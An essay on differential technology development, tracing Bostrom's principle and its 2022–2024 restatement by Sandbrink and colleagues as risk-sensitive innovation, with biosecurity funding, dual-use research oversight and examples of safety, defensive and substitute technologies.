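# Differential Technology Development as a Responsible Innovation Principle

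## The original principle and its restatement

Differential technology development is an approach to technology policy that aims to reduce harm by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Regulators usually consider dangerous technologies one at a time, whereas this approach considers how technologies affect one another. Some technologies make others less dangerous or can replace harmful ones, so a society is safer if it has them early. Governments and other funders can try to achieve this by spending more on the protective technology, holding back the dangerous one, or both. Solar power is a familiar example. Its backers wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, and its falling price lets countries cut emissions without giving up electricity.

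The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development" in a paper on existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors restated it as a principle of responsible innovation, a tradition of research policy that tries to steer science and technology towards socially acceptable ends during their development. They have since revised the restatement twice and renamed it in the second revision.

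### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that probably nobody can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence, to some degree, how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", and singled out those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology, for example, defences should be in place before many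 independent powers can acquire the weapons, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain again.

The wording that later writers quote comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, he advises society to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", particularly any that make an existential catastrophe more likely. Society should also speed up helpful technologies, and give priority to those that lower existential risks, whether the risks come from nature or from other technologies. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, repeated the 2014 wording and credited it to the 2002 paper, but the sentence in that paper is different. It does not mention natural risks, and it emphasizes technologies that act on other technologies. In that respect, it is closer to the later version by Sandbrink and his co-authors.

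In a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credited the principle to the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although it was first stated in 2002. One of those colleagues, Anders Sandberg, later wrote a book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, that also cites *Superintelligence* for the first statement of the concept.

### Why order matters even if every technology arrives

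In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses an imagined case to answer the obvious objection that slowing a technology is futile. A forum introduction called *Differential technological development* reproduces the case at length. A policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because of what might grow out of it, and scientists protest that if the technology is feasible, someone will develop it whatever the policymaker does. Bostrom observes that people almost never make this argument against increasing funding, though it should apply there too, since there seems little reason to pay for work that others will do anyway.

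He gave researchers' self-interest as one explanation and national interest as another. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to its inventors and their country, and a larger harm H to the world. If someone will develop it in any case, H is unavoidable, so even a fairly altruistic country may as well gain B. When every country reasons this way, the prediction that someone will develop the technology comes true.

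The scientists' protest rests on a general claim, the technological completion conjecture. As formulated in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), it holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays its results, because either people reach the same capability by another route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg offers historical examples in support. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters appeared, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, most of which existed by 1991.

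Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do. Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is false in a strict sense, since time and matter are finite while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. He finds this objection uninteresting and cares instead about whether an advanced civilisation could acquire any significant capability that some person or small group in it wanted. That claim is more sensible, but the historical examples do not test it, because they are all inventions that were eventually made, and an idea that nobody ever took up again leaves little trace.

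The original principle holds whether or not the conjecture is true, because the conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually have, not when they will have them. The relative timing of a weapon and the defence against it matters more than how soon either arrives. Suppose that a new weapon would arrive in twenty years and the defence in thirty, leaving the world exposed for ten years. If funders bring the defence forward by ten years, or regulators delay the weapon by ten, the exposure disappears, although both technologies still arrive. Slowing all research by ten years would postpone the exposure without shortening it.

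Bostrom adds that if the defence cannot come first, shortening the gap before it arrives still helps, since other countermeasures, or luck, may prevent disaster in the meantime. Timing also determines what kind of society receives an invention, so if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling dangerous technologies, the most dangerous ones should come late. Sandberg's chapter makes the same point on a larger scale with two counterfactual histories. He suggests that the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if people had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages. (The earliest documented inoculation against smallpox, in China, dates from 1549, half a century after Columbus.) And if rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements off the planet by the time it could destroy itself on Earth. Neither story shows that anyone could have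 arranged the better order, and the second relies on generous assumptions about early rocketry.

Bostrom acknowledged that if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if the attacker keeps the advantage even after technology has matured, developing technologies in a better order only gains time.

An argument from sequence can also support hurrying a technology that is itself an existential risk. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, despite its dangers. He reasoned that humanity would have to face those dangers at some point, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Sandberg reports a similar argument for a "cautious but speedy approach to AI" and says that AI safety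 researchers still dispute it.

### The restatement of 2022

Miles Brundage (2015) reviewed *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He called the principle "hard to disagree with" but found little in the book about which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do it. He pointed to the literature on responsible innovation as evidence of how complicated it is to intervene in innovation while it is under way. Seven years later, Sandbrink and his co-authors engaged with the same literature.

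Their preprint, *Differential technology development*, appeared in October 2022. Sandberg gives the restated principle in one line: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." An interaction here is any case in which one technology changes the risk another poses. The authors sort technologies into four categories: risk-increasing technologies, safety technologies that modify them, defensive technologies that reduce their risk without modifying them, and substitute technologies that offer similar benefits at less risk.

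The restated principle is narrower than Bostrom's 2014 wording in one way and wider in another. It is narrower because it covers only technologies that make other technologies safer. The original principle favours a survey telescope that finds asteroids, since it reduces a natural existential risk, but the restated principle does not cover it. The restatement is wider because its definition no longer refers to existential risk. Technologies that do slow, insidious harm now count as risk-increasing, as do those that could cause a catastrophe, which is why the authors can use low-emission energy as their model.

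Four of the five authors had Oxford affiliations. Sandbrink was a doctoral researcher in medicine and, like Hamish Hobbs, belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre. Allan Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Sandberg at the Oxford Martin School. Jacob Swett worked at altLabs, a company in Berkeley, California. In their forum summary, Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that people had discussed Bostrom's concept fairly widely, but only "within a limited community". They wanted to make it accessible to researchers and policymakers outside that community and to establish where it could be used. To their knowledge, no academic article had tried to set out the principle comprehensively.

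The preprint is addressed to people who can alter the timing of a technology. Its abstract mentions government research funding, technology regulation, philanthropic funders of research and development, and corporate social responsibility. Its advice is practicable only when it is possible to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to intervene in its timing relative to others. The authors found both "sometimes viable". Bostrom had conceded the need for foresight in 2019, when he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball stands for a technology that devastates civilisation by default. He wrote that differential development makes no real sense if every colour comes as a complete surprise, so he suggested giving the balls textures that offer a clue to their colour.

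Sandbrink and colleagues kept a name close to Bostrom's because they thought it fit the responsible innovation literature best. The leading alternatives they considered were "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". They did see merit in defining technology more broadly to include methods and the design of institutions, or in extending the concept beyond technology altogether.

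### Three versions

The authors posted a revision of the preprint in December 2023. A peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024. The abstracts differ in substance as well as style.

| | Preprint, October 2022 | Revision, December 2023 | Journal article, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks" | "An innovation governance consideration for navigating technology risks" | "Leveraging interactions between technologies to navigate technology risks" |
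| Standing of the idea | A "principle" | An "approach" and "one lens" | An "approach" |
| What to do with risk-increasing technologies | Delay | Delay or halt | Delay or halt |
| Use late in the spread of a harmful technology | Still possible | No mention | No mention |
| Risks from synthetic biology and AI | "Potential catastrophic risks" | "Potential risks" | "Risks" |

The abstracts give no reasons for these changes, so any explanation is inference. The largest change was dropping the word "principle". A principle guides action, whereas in the revision Sandbrink and colleagues offered a way to generate options that would "then undergo more holistic consideration", and added that it was no substitute for broader responsible innovation governance. Sandberg mentions in the chapter that the paper was then under review, and referees may well have asked for a more modest claim. By 2024 the abstract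 had lost some of this modesty, since the sentence about "one lens" was gone, but the word "principle" had not returned.

"Delay or halt" is stronger advice than "delay". It is also hard to reconcile with the technological completion conjecture, which implies that a halt to any important capability is only a long delay.

Both later abstracts omit the 2022 claim that the principle could still help "even late in the diffusion of a harmful technology", but the authors probably still held it. They both open with low-emission energy, which is an example of late use, because fossil fuels had spread across the world long before solar panels could compete with them. The claim matters a good deal to policymakers, who often learn of a harm only after a technology has spread.

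The new name, "risk-sensitive innovation", was not one of the leading alternatives that the authors reported in 2022. It drops the visible link to Bostrom's "differential technological development", and the abstract no longer uses the phrase "responsible innovation", but Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) list both terms as keywords. Both revisions kept the three kinds of risk-reducing technology, the two conditions, and the two fields where the authors most wanted to apply them, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

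## The biosecurity problem behind the restatement

Jonas Sandbrink, the restatement's first author, came to the subject through biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse or accidental release of dangerous organisms. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A method that helps a laboratory make a better vaccine may also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Governments and funders have usually handled this risk by reviewing research projects one at a time. Sandbrink came to think these reviews could stop the worst experiments but still miss much of the danger.

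### Reviewing one project at a time

In 2021, for example, American rules required federally funded institutions to assess dual-use risks only for seven classes of experiment on fifteen listed agents, as *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) explains. A separate framework covered public funding for work that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. Otherwise, scientists could choose whether to raise concerns. Canada required every institution that worked with pathogens or toxins to assess all its research, regardless of who funded it. Most countries had much less oversight. Only 1% of countries adequately reviewed research on especially dangerous pathogens, according to the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of national preparedness.

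Even the American rules had large gaps. In *Widening the Framework for Regulation of Dual-Use Research*, Sandbrink, Musunuri and Monrad counted 24,197 American publications on the COVID-19 virus by late August 2020. The federal government had funded 2,313 of them, so federal policy did not necessarily apply to the other 90%. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) adds that the standards were vague, since scientists had to judge whether a more infectious pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", and that self-regulating committees did much of the checking. Journals sometimes caught a problem that everyone else had missed, but by then the money had been spent and the findings might already have spread through talks and preprints.

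Better rules could close these gaps without changing the practice of reviewing each project separately. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Panoptic dual-use management*, Sandbrink (2023) accepts that project review works for high-risk research, but argues that it fails to address risks from "a more diffuse set of research and technologies". The thesis includes case studies of the search for new viruses in wildlife and the engineering of viruses for vaccines and gene therapy. Gene therapists modify viruses to carry treatments into patients' cells. They have no interest in weapons, but some of their general-purpose methods could also work on dangerous viruses. A reviewer will reasonably conclude that one such project is not too dangerous, and hundreds of reviewers can do the same while the ability to engineer viruses spreads.

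The 2022 preprint *Differential technology development* similarly criticizes responsible innovation for having "largely focused on shaping individual technologies". In both cases, the proposed answer is to look at the whole collection and ask which parts could be replaced with something safer.

### The case of self-spreading vaccines

Vaccinating wild animals could stop some diseases before they reach people, but somebody normally has to get the vaccine to each animal. The biologists Scott Nuismer and James Bull were among those who proposed self-spreading vaccines, engineered viruses that would immunize animals as they passed from one to another. National Geographic reported that researchers were developing such vaccines against Ebola, Lassa fever and bovine tuberculosis.

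Sandbrink, Watson and colleagues (2021) objected in a letter, *Safety and security concerns regarding transmissible vaccines*. According to a summary in the student newspaper The Varsity (2022), their safety concern was that nobody can predict how such a vaccine would evolve in the wild, where it might even become a pathogen. Their security concern was that research on making engineered viruses spread well could help someone build a weapon. Reason magazine quotes their conclusion that the risks "outweigh potential benefits". They recommended transferable vaccines instead, which pass from a treated animal to those it touches but spread no further.

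Supporters of self-spreading vaccines had answers to the safety concerns. Nuismer told the magazine *Discover* that evolution would most likely strip out the added material and return the virus to its natural state. Designers could also keep transmission so low that each infection caused fewer than one new infection on average, and the vaccine would die out, although a vaccine that dies out quickly loses some of its advantage over a transferable one. These are reasonable replies to the fear of an accident, but they do not address the security concern, because the knowledge of how to make an engineered virus spread would outlast the vaccine. The dispute continued, and *Spreading Protection* (Griffiths, 2024) describes a group of researchers from several sectors who proposed commitments for developing these vaccines responsibly.

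A regulator who considered only the self-spreading vaccine could only have allowed or forbidden it. Sandbrink and his co-authors also asked what else could protect the animals. Under the restated principle, a transferable vaccine is a substitute technology, though an imperfect one because it reaches fewer animals per dose. That could matter a great deal in a large and remote population.

Vaccines for people raise the same kind of choice, and funders were already making it without much attention to dual-use risk. Sandbrink, Musunuri and Monrad found that American federal funding for vaccines that use an engineered virus as a carrier grew by an average of 0.9% a year between 2009 and 2014, and by 14.3% a year after the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014. By November 2019 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, had put $279 million of its $458 million for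 vaccine research into this approach. There were good medical reasons, since every Ebola vaccine approved for emergency use by then was of this type. But some of the money also paid for progress in engineering viruses. Musunuri and colleagues suggested favouring mRNA vaccines, which developers can produce quickly and which carry few dual-use risks.

### "Delay, detect, defend"

In August 2022, shortly before the preprint appeared, Sandbrink discussed these ideas on the podcast Hear This Idea with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the letter on vaccines. In the episode, *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Sandbrink said that differential technology development was particularly important to biosecurity. He said it meant delaying the ability to create pandemics until societies could reliably contain them, and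 Esvelt's version was "Delay, detect, defend."

Esvelt did not expect the delay to last, because there are too many ways to make a virus more transmissible and some well-meaning scientist will eventually publish one. Delay was still worthwhile because it gave others time to build detection systems and defences. Esvelt was applying Bostrom's argument about the weapon and the defence against it, on the assumption that the weapon will arrive.

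The defences have to be ready early because a pandemic can spread faster than vaccines can be developed. Esvelt noted that the Omicron variant had infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of first being sequenced, while Sandbrink said the first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year to develop. Both therefore wanted protection that works against pathogens not yet identified, such as good protective equipment and routine genetic monitoring of wastewater.

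Sandbrink divided delay into three tasks: stopping the most dangerous research, restricting access to sensitive data and materials (for example, by screening orders for synthetic DNA), and shifting the mix of biotechnology towards less risky methods. Project review can stop dangerous research, but to shift the mix, a funder has to compare projects. Sandbrink complained that funders choose projects for their promise and consider risk only afterwards, and he wanted them to weigh both from the start. For example, a funder should prefer a gene therapy that uses no virus to an equally promising one that relies on an engineered virus. He called this "differential technology development to some extent in action".

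Esvelt made a rough calculation about the search for animal viruses that could cause pandemics. Suppose scientists find one, publish it, and thereby prevent it from ever infecting people naturally. There are probably hundreds of such viruses, so Esvelt gave this one a 1 in 100 chance of causing a natural pandemic this century if the scientists hadn't found it. Finding it therefore prevents 0.01 expected pandemics. But suppose publication also creates a 1% chance each year that someone will release the virus deliberately. Over a century, that adds about one expected pandemic, a hundred times as many as the research prevented.

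The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% annual chance of misuse. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would equal the benefit. The calculation is still useful because it shows which number the two sides would have to argue about.

### Dual-use risk as an external cost

The thesis turns the idea of comparing projects into a method that Sandbrink calls panoptic (all-seeing) dual-use management. The method is meant to cover ordinary research as well as the few most dangerous experiments. Sandbrink modelled it on efforts to reduce carbon emissions.

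Sandbrink's argument begins with the economic idea of an external cost, which falls on people other than the person making the decision. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal but not for the damage to the climate, and so burns more than is good for everyone. A carbon tax makes owners take that damage into account. It gives every emitter a reason to emit less, so the policy doesn't depend on identifying the worst power stations and closing them. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a powerful new method gets the credit while the rest of the world bears the added risk. Sandbrink wants researchers and their funders to have a similar reason to choose less risky projects.

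The next step is to estimate the risk. Sandbrink sketches a framework for sorting virological research into tiers, and the earlier paper with Musunuri and Monrad suggests what the tiers could look like. Direct work on eradicated or officially listed agents would belong in the highest tier, and work on their close relatives in the next. Research on any other agent would count as a potential concern if it might produce dangerous insights that apply elsewhere.

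Finally, somebody has to act on the scores. Sandbrink's main example is a funding body that uses them as a tiebreaker between borderline projects.

Suppose a funder can afford one more grant and has two proposals to treat the same inherited disease. Reviewers expect each to produce 100 units of benefit. Proposal A delivers the treatment with an engineered virus and imposes an expected harm of 5 units on the rest of the world. Proposal B uses no virus and has an expected harm of 1 unit. Both would easily pass a regulator that stops only projects with an expected harm above 50. The funder has no reason to prefer either proposal unless it also scores them for harm. If it does, it chooses B, and the expected net benefit to society is 99 units instead of 95.

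Each decision prevents only a little harm, but project review misses this harm because each project does so little. Two hundred projects like A would do 1,000 units of expected harm, twenty times the regulator's limit, without giving the regulator a reason to stop any of them. The tiebreaker helps only when a safer rival is equally good. If such rivals existed for 20 of the 200 projects, choosing them would prevent 80 units of expected harm, or 8% of the total. Sandbrink expects a further gain because applicants who know that the less risky proposal wins a close contest have a reason to propose less risky work.

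A tiebreaker is also much weaker than a carbon tax. If A's expected benefit were 101 units and B's were 100, a funder using the tiebreaker would choose A, although its net benefit is three units lower. A funder who subtracted the expected harm from the benefit, as Sandbrink seemed to favour in the interview, would still choose B. The tiebreaker is probably easier to adopt because it never requires a funder to reject the project with the larger expected benefit.

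Dual-use risk is only partly comparable to carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and engineers can measure it, but nobody can measure dual-use risk in this way. The risks of separate projects also do not simply add up, since one paper may supply the missing step that makes several harmless ones dangerous. Closing a power station stops its emissions, but nobody can withdraw a method that others have learned. Rough tiers of risk are therefore more realistic than an exact price.

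*Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern* (Jones, DeMenno and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed managing dual-use risk across a portfolio, and it treated the funding stage as the right place to intervene.

### Can anyone score the risk?

Any such scheme depends on the scores, and experts disagree about them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink wrote that disagreement over risks and benefits had helped stall the debate about experiments that enhance pathogens. A reader replied with an example from a 2021 World Health Organization report, in which experts scored various issues from 1 to 100 for impact and plausibility. The scores for one issue, the lack of a global framework for dual-use research, appeared to range from 1 to 99. The experts were judging a policy problem rather than a research project, so the example is only indirect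 evidence that such scores are unreliable.

Sandbrink proposed pooling expert opinions, for instance on an online platform that seeks consensus, and ranking broad categories of research. The think tank IFP recommended a shared questionnaire and checks on whether institutions apply definitions consistently. Yes-or-no reviews also depend on judgement. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, decided that a proposal to modify coronaviruses fell outside its framework for the riskiest work, while the Pentagon's research agency rejected a similar proposal from the same organisation.

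A better defence, at least of the tiebreaker, is that mistakes would do little harm. If the scores were pure noise, the funder would be choosing at random between two equally good projects, which is what it would have done anyway. Mistakes in the incentives could do more harm, because a field that wrongly received a bad score could lose good researchers for years.

Accurate scores might also do harm, because a public list of the riskiest projects would be useful to someone looking for dangerous ideas. Sandbrink warned about this in the forum post, which suggested that a non-profit could collect information on grants and publish risk scores for them. In the interview, Esvelt said that he and Sandbrink often debated whether drawing attention to such risks would save lives.

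A funder could keep its scores private, but it would then lose some of the benefit. The post's example of a successful scheme, the American register of toxic emissions, worked solely by requiring factories to disclose their pollution publicly. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows claimed that emissions fell by 40% within four years. A reasonable compromise would be to publish general criteria for the tiers and keep the scores of individual projects confidential. Applicants would know roughly how to improve their chances, and outsiders would learn little about any particular study.

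One funder's scores would not bind another, so a project narrowly rejected in one country might be funded elsewhere. Sandbrink accepts in the thesis that no single measure is enough and recommends overlapping measures across institutions and countries.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

American policy has since become much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules), but most purely computational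 work remains legal.

Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on possible consequences. This addresses one of Sandbrink's complaints, since research on a harmless virus no longer escapes scrutiny merely because the virus is unlisted.

But the government still reviews one project at a time. Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution analyse its risks and benefits. A single independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and it may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that reported no problem. The board decides whether a project falls within the prohibited category, without considering whether another proposal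 could achieve the same end more safely. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

Even some supporters of regulation dislike the wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter rules, who thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for funding safer facilities and training instead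 of imposing a ban.

The tuberculosis projects show a problem with any rule that can only permit or forbid research. Regulators who define danger narrowly miss the diffuse risks that concerned Sandbrink, but a broad definition would halt useful, low-risk work. With graded scores, a funder could let a tuberculosis study compete for money and weigh its modest risk only when the decision is close.

The three largest funders of life sciences in the United Kingdom also review proposals for dual-use potential. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), a non-profit organisation, published guidance developed with members of the International Bio Funders' Compact. Its article *Risky Business* advises funders to screen every proposal quickly and reserve detailed assessment for those that need it. That would bring ordinary research under review, as Sandbrink wanted, but a funder could follow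 the advice without comparing proposals with one another.

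## Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

### Four definitions and two questions

A funder comparing technologies by their effects on one another needs to know how the three risk-reducing categories in the restated principle differ. As Sandbrink and colleagues define them, safety technologies reduce risk "by modifying risk-increasing technologies", defensive technologies reduce it without changing the risky technology, and substitutes offer much the same benefits "while featuring less risk".

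A new technology that modifies the risky one is a safety technology. One that doesn't modify it is a substitute if it delivers the benefit people wanted from the risky technology, and a defensive technology otherwise.

A coal-fired power station, for example, damages the climate by emitting carbon dioxide. Carbon capture equipment removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust so that the operator can store the gas underground. This changes the station itself, so the equipment is a safety technology. A solar farm produces electricity without changing the station, so it is a substitute technology. A sea wall protects a town from the rising sea without changing the station or producing electricity, so it is a defensive technology.

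| | Does it modify the risky technology? | Does it deliver the same benefit? | Who has to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Yes | The risky technology still delivers it | The makers or users of the risky technology |
| Defensive technology | No | No | The people at risk, or someone able to protect them |
| Substitute technology | No | Yes | People who would otherwise use the risky technology |

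The questions have to be asked in this order because a modified technology usually still delivers its old benefit. For example, a coal-fired power station with carbon capture produces electricity at less risk to the climate, so in a different order it would count as a substitute for a station without carbon capture.

The best practical reason for keeping the categories apart is the difference in cooperation shown in the last column, although the definitions do not mention it. A town needs the owner's agreement to fit carbon capture to a power station, but not to build a sea wall.

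### A pair of technologies and a named risk

Which category a technology belongs to depends on the risky technology and the risk being considered, as the history of refrigerants shows. Early refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, all of which could poison a household if they leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled food just as well without poisoning anyone, so they were an excellent substitute technology for that risk, but they later turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers then replaced many of them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which still damage ozone, though less, and also warm the climate.

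Replacements for ozone-depleting substances such as CFCs are a good example of substitutes, as Sandberg says in the chapter *Differential technology development*, but CFCs were themselves substitutes for earlier refrigerants that posed a different risk. *The low‐carbon risk society* (Sovacool, 2024) lists both changes of refrigerant among 75 cases in which reducing one risk created or worsened another. It also lists replacing coal with nuclear power and replacing nuclear power with coal. Either change can seem sensible, because nuclear power reduces the risk to the climate but, as the blog post *d/acc* points out, leaves radioactive waste and makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

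The later versions of the restated principle refer more clearly to specific risks than the first. The abstract of the 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, mentions technologies that "reduce risks from other technologies". The 2023 revision refers to reducing "a specific risk across a technology portfolio", and the 2024 article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, refers to "specific risks". This small change is useful because a funder who has to name the risk cannot simply call nuclear power a risk-reducing technology.

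It also helps to name who bears the risk. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants partly by shifting danger onto people in smaller cars. Flood barriers can likewise increase erosion on neighbouring land.

Sometimes the same technology protects people with opposite aims. Another forum post, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, observes that encryption can keep dangerous biological information from hackers and can also hide images of child abuse from the police. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that AI does not inherently favour attack or defence.

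### Where one technology ends

It can be hard to tell whether something "modifies" a technology, because that depends on where one technology ends and another begins. Sandberg classes seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags as defensive technologies because they add features without changing "the basic car technology".

That fairly describes a seat belt, which a mechanic can bolt into an old car. A crumple zone is harder to describe as an addition, because it is a part of the car's body that folds in a crash and absorbs some of the force, and nobody can sensibly add one after the car leaves the factory. Sandberg could reply that the basic technology is an engine moving a cabin on wheels, which the crumple zone doesn't change. But carbon capture doesn't change the basic technology of burning coal to make steam either, and he classes it as a safety technology.

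The whole product, as somebody builds, buys or regulates it, is a more consistent unit. On that basis, crumple zones, seat belts and carbon capture are safety technologies, while a roadside crash barrier is a defensive technology. This differs from Sandberg's classification but fits the published definitions better. It is also more useful to a government, which can put up crash barriers itself but has to persuade or compel carmakers to change their cars.

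Sandberg also counts tools for monitoring compliance, such as trustworthy verification methods, as safety technologies. Some of these tools modify the product, like a tamper-proof seal on a reactor. But a seismometer that detects a nuclear test thousands of miles away doesn't alter any weapon. It is a safety technology only if the treaty and the armed forces that hold the weapons count as part of the product. If the product is just the weapon, the seismometer is closer to a defence, and other countries can run it without the weapon owner's consent, which inspectors would need to enter a military base.

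Where the boundary is drawn matters much less for the self-spreading vaccines that Sandbrink criticized. Sandberg suggests that developers who insist on delivering such vaccines with viruses could at least use methods that make the modifications non-heritable. He calls these methods a substitute, which they are for a self-spreading vaccine, but if the technology is defined as any vaccine carried by a virus, they modify it and are therefore a safety technology. The vaccine's developers have to adopt the methods in either case, so a funder would do much the same thing under either label.

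Sandberg calls the work on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers a clear example of differential technology development. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a sufficiently powerful one could break much of the encryption now in use. Sandberg describes America's National Security Agency, Google and others as racing to have resistant encryption in place before such a machine exists.

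Quantum-resistant encryption is better classed as a defensive technology than as a substitute. It protects against quantum computers without modifying them or performing their calculations. It looks like a substitute for older encryption because it keeps the same secrets with less risk of exposure. But older encryption, though vulnerable, isn't a risk-increasing technology in the paper's sense, because the danger comes from the quantum computer.

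Still, the defence works only by replacing what people already use. Banks, browser makers and phone companies have to remove encryption that works today to avoid a loss that may be years away. They also have to do it early, because a spy can record a message now and decrypt it once a capable enough computer exists. Anyone planning the change therefore has to consider the obstacles facing substitutes as well as those facing defences.

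### Getting people to use a safety technology

Sandberg's other example of a safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops it from exploding unless someone enters the right code. These locks began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s. But Sandberg says in a footnote that the armed forces resented them, were slow to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

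The story about the zeros comes from Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who had served on a missile launch crew. Blair (2015) defended it after the US Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, an American land-based nuclear missile. According to Blair, each underground control centre had a panel with eight small dials, and a launch command would work only if the dials showed the right code. Until 1977 the code was 00000000, which every crew knew, and the launch checklist included a step to make sure the dials were set to it.

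Blair's evidence is good. A technical manual from 1973 listed eight zeros as the normal setting, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual was the first to include an instruction for crews to enter an unlock code, which they would receive with the launch order.

The panel, however, was not a permissive action link. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, had explained the difference years before in reply to an earlier note by Blair. A permissive action link is inside the bomb, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, so it still protects the bomb if somebody removes it from the missile (Bellovin 2004, *The secret code is 00000000*). The panel controlled only the missile. Sandberg's footnote confuses the two devices.

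The bomb locks and the missile panel were also meant for different risks. The locks let the United States keep control of weapons that its allies physically held. They also protected weapons stationed near West Germany's eastern border, where an invading army might capture them or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. Bellovin wrote that the locks had nothing to do with disobedient American launch crews. The missile panel could have stopped an unauthorized launch from an American silo, but not while every crew knew its code.

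So the zeros are good evidence about safety technologies in general, even though they are poor evidence about permissive action links. The missiles had the device, but the risk remained because the people in charge had a reason not to use it properly. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a legitimate launch. That possibility was a serious drawback for the armed forces, while most of the device's benefit went to everyone else.

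The armed forces were more willing to accept a lock when it gave them something they wanted. Permissive action links let the Pentagon keep nuclear weapons with its forward units, which would otherwise have been reckless. The real missile codes were introduced because the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members. The remaining crews would have to work more often, so it decided to let one member sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. An official history quoted by Blair describes the new equipment as the way to prevent an unauthorized launch while one of them slept.

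Carbon capture has a similar problem. The equipment is expensive to install and uses energy, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the plant's owner. *Multi-sector technology diffusion in urgent net-zero transitions* examined Norway, where several industries took up carbon capture at once, and found that their differing needs and technical solutions also created uncertainty and slowed its spread.

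In a passage of the 2023 revision quoted by *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and his co-authors concede that "delaying or making technologies safer may be difficult" unless one developer or a few coordinated ones lead the field. They think international organisations may have the most leverage over technologies that affect global power.

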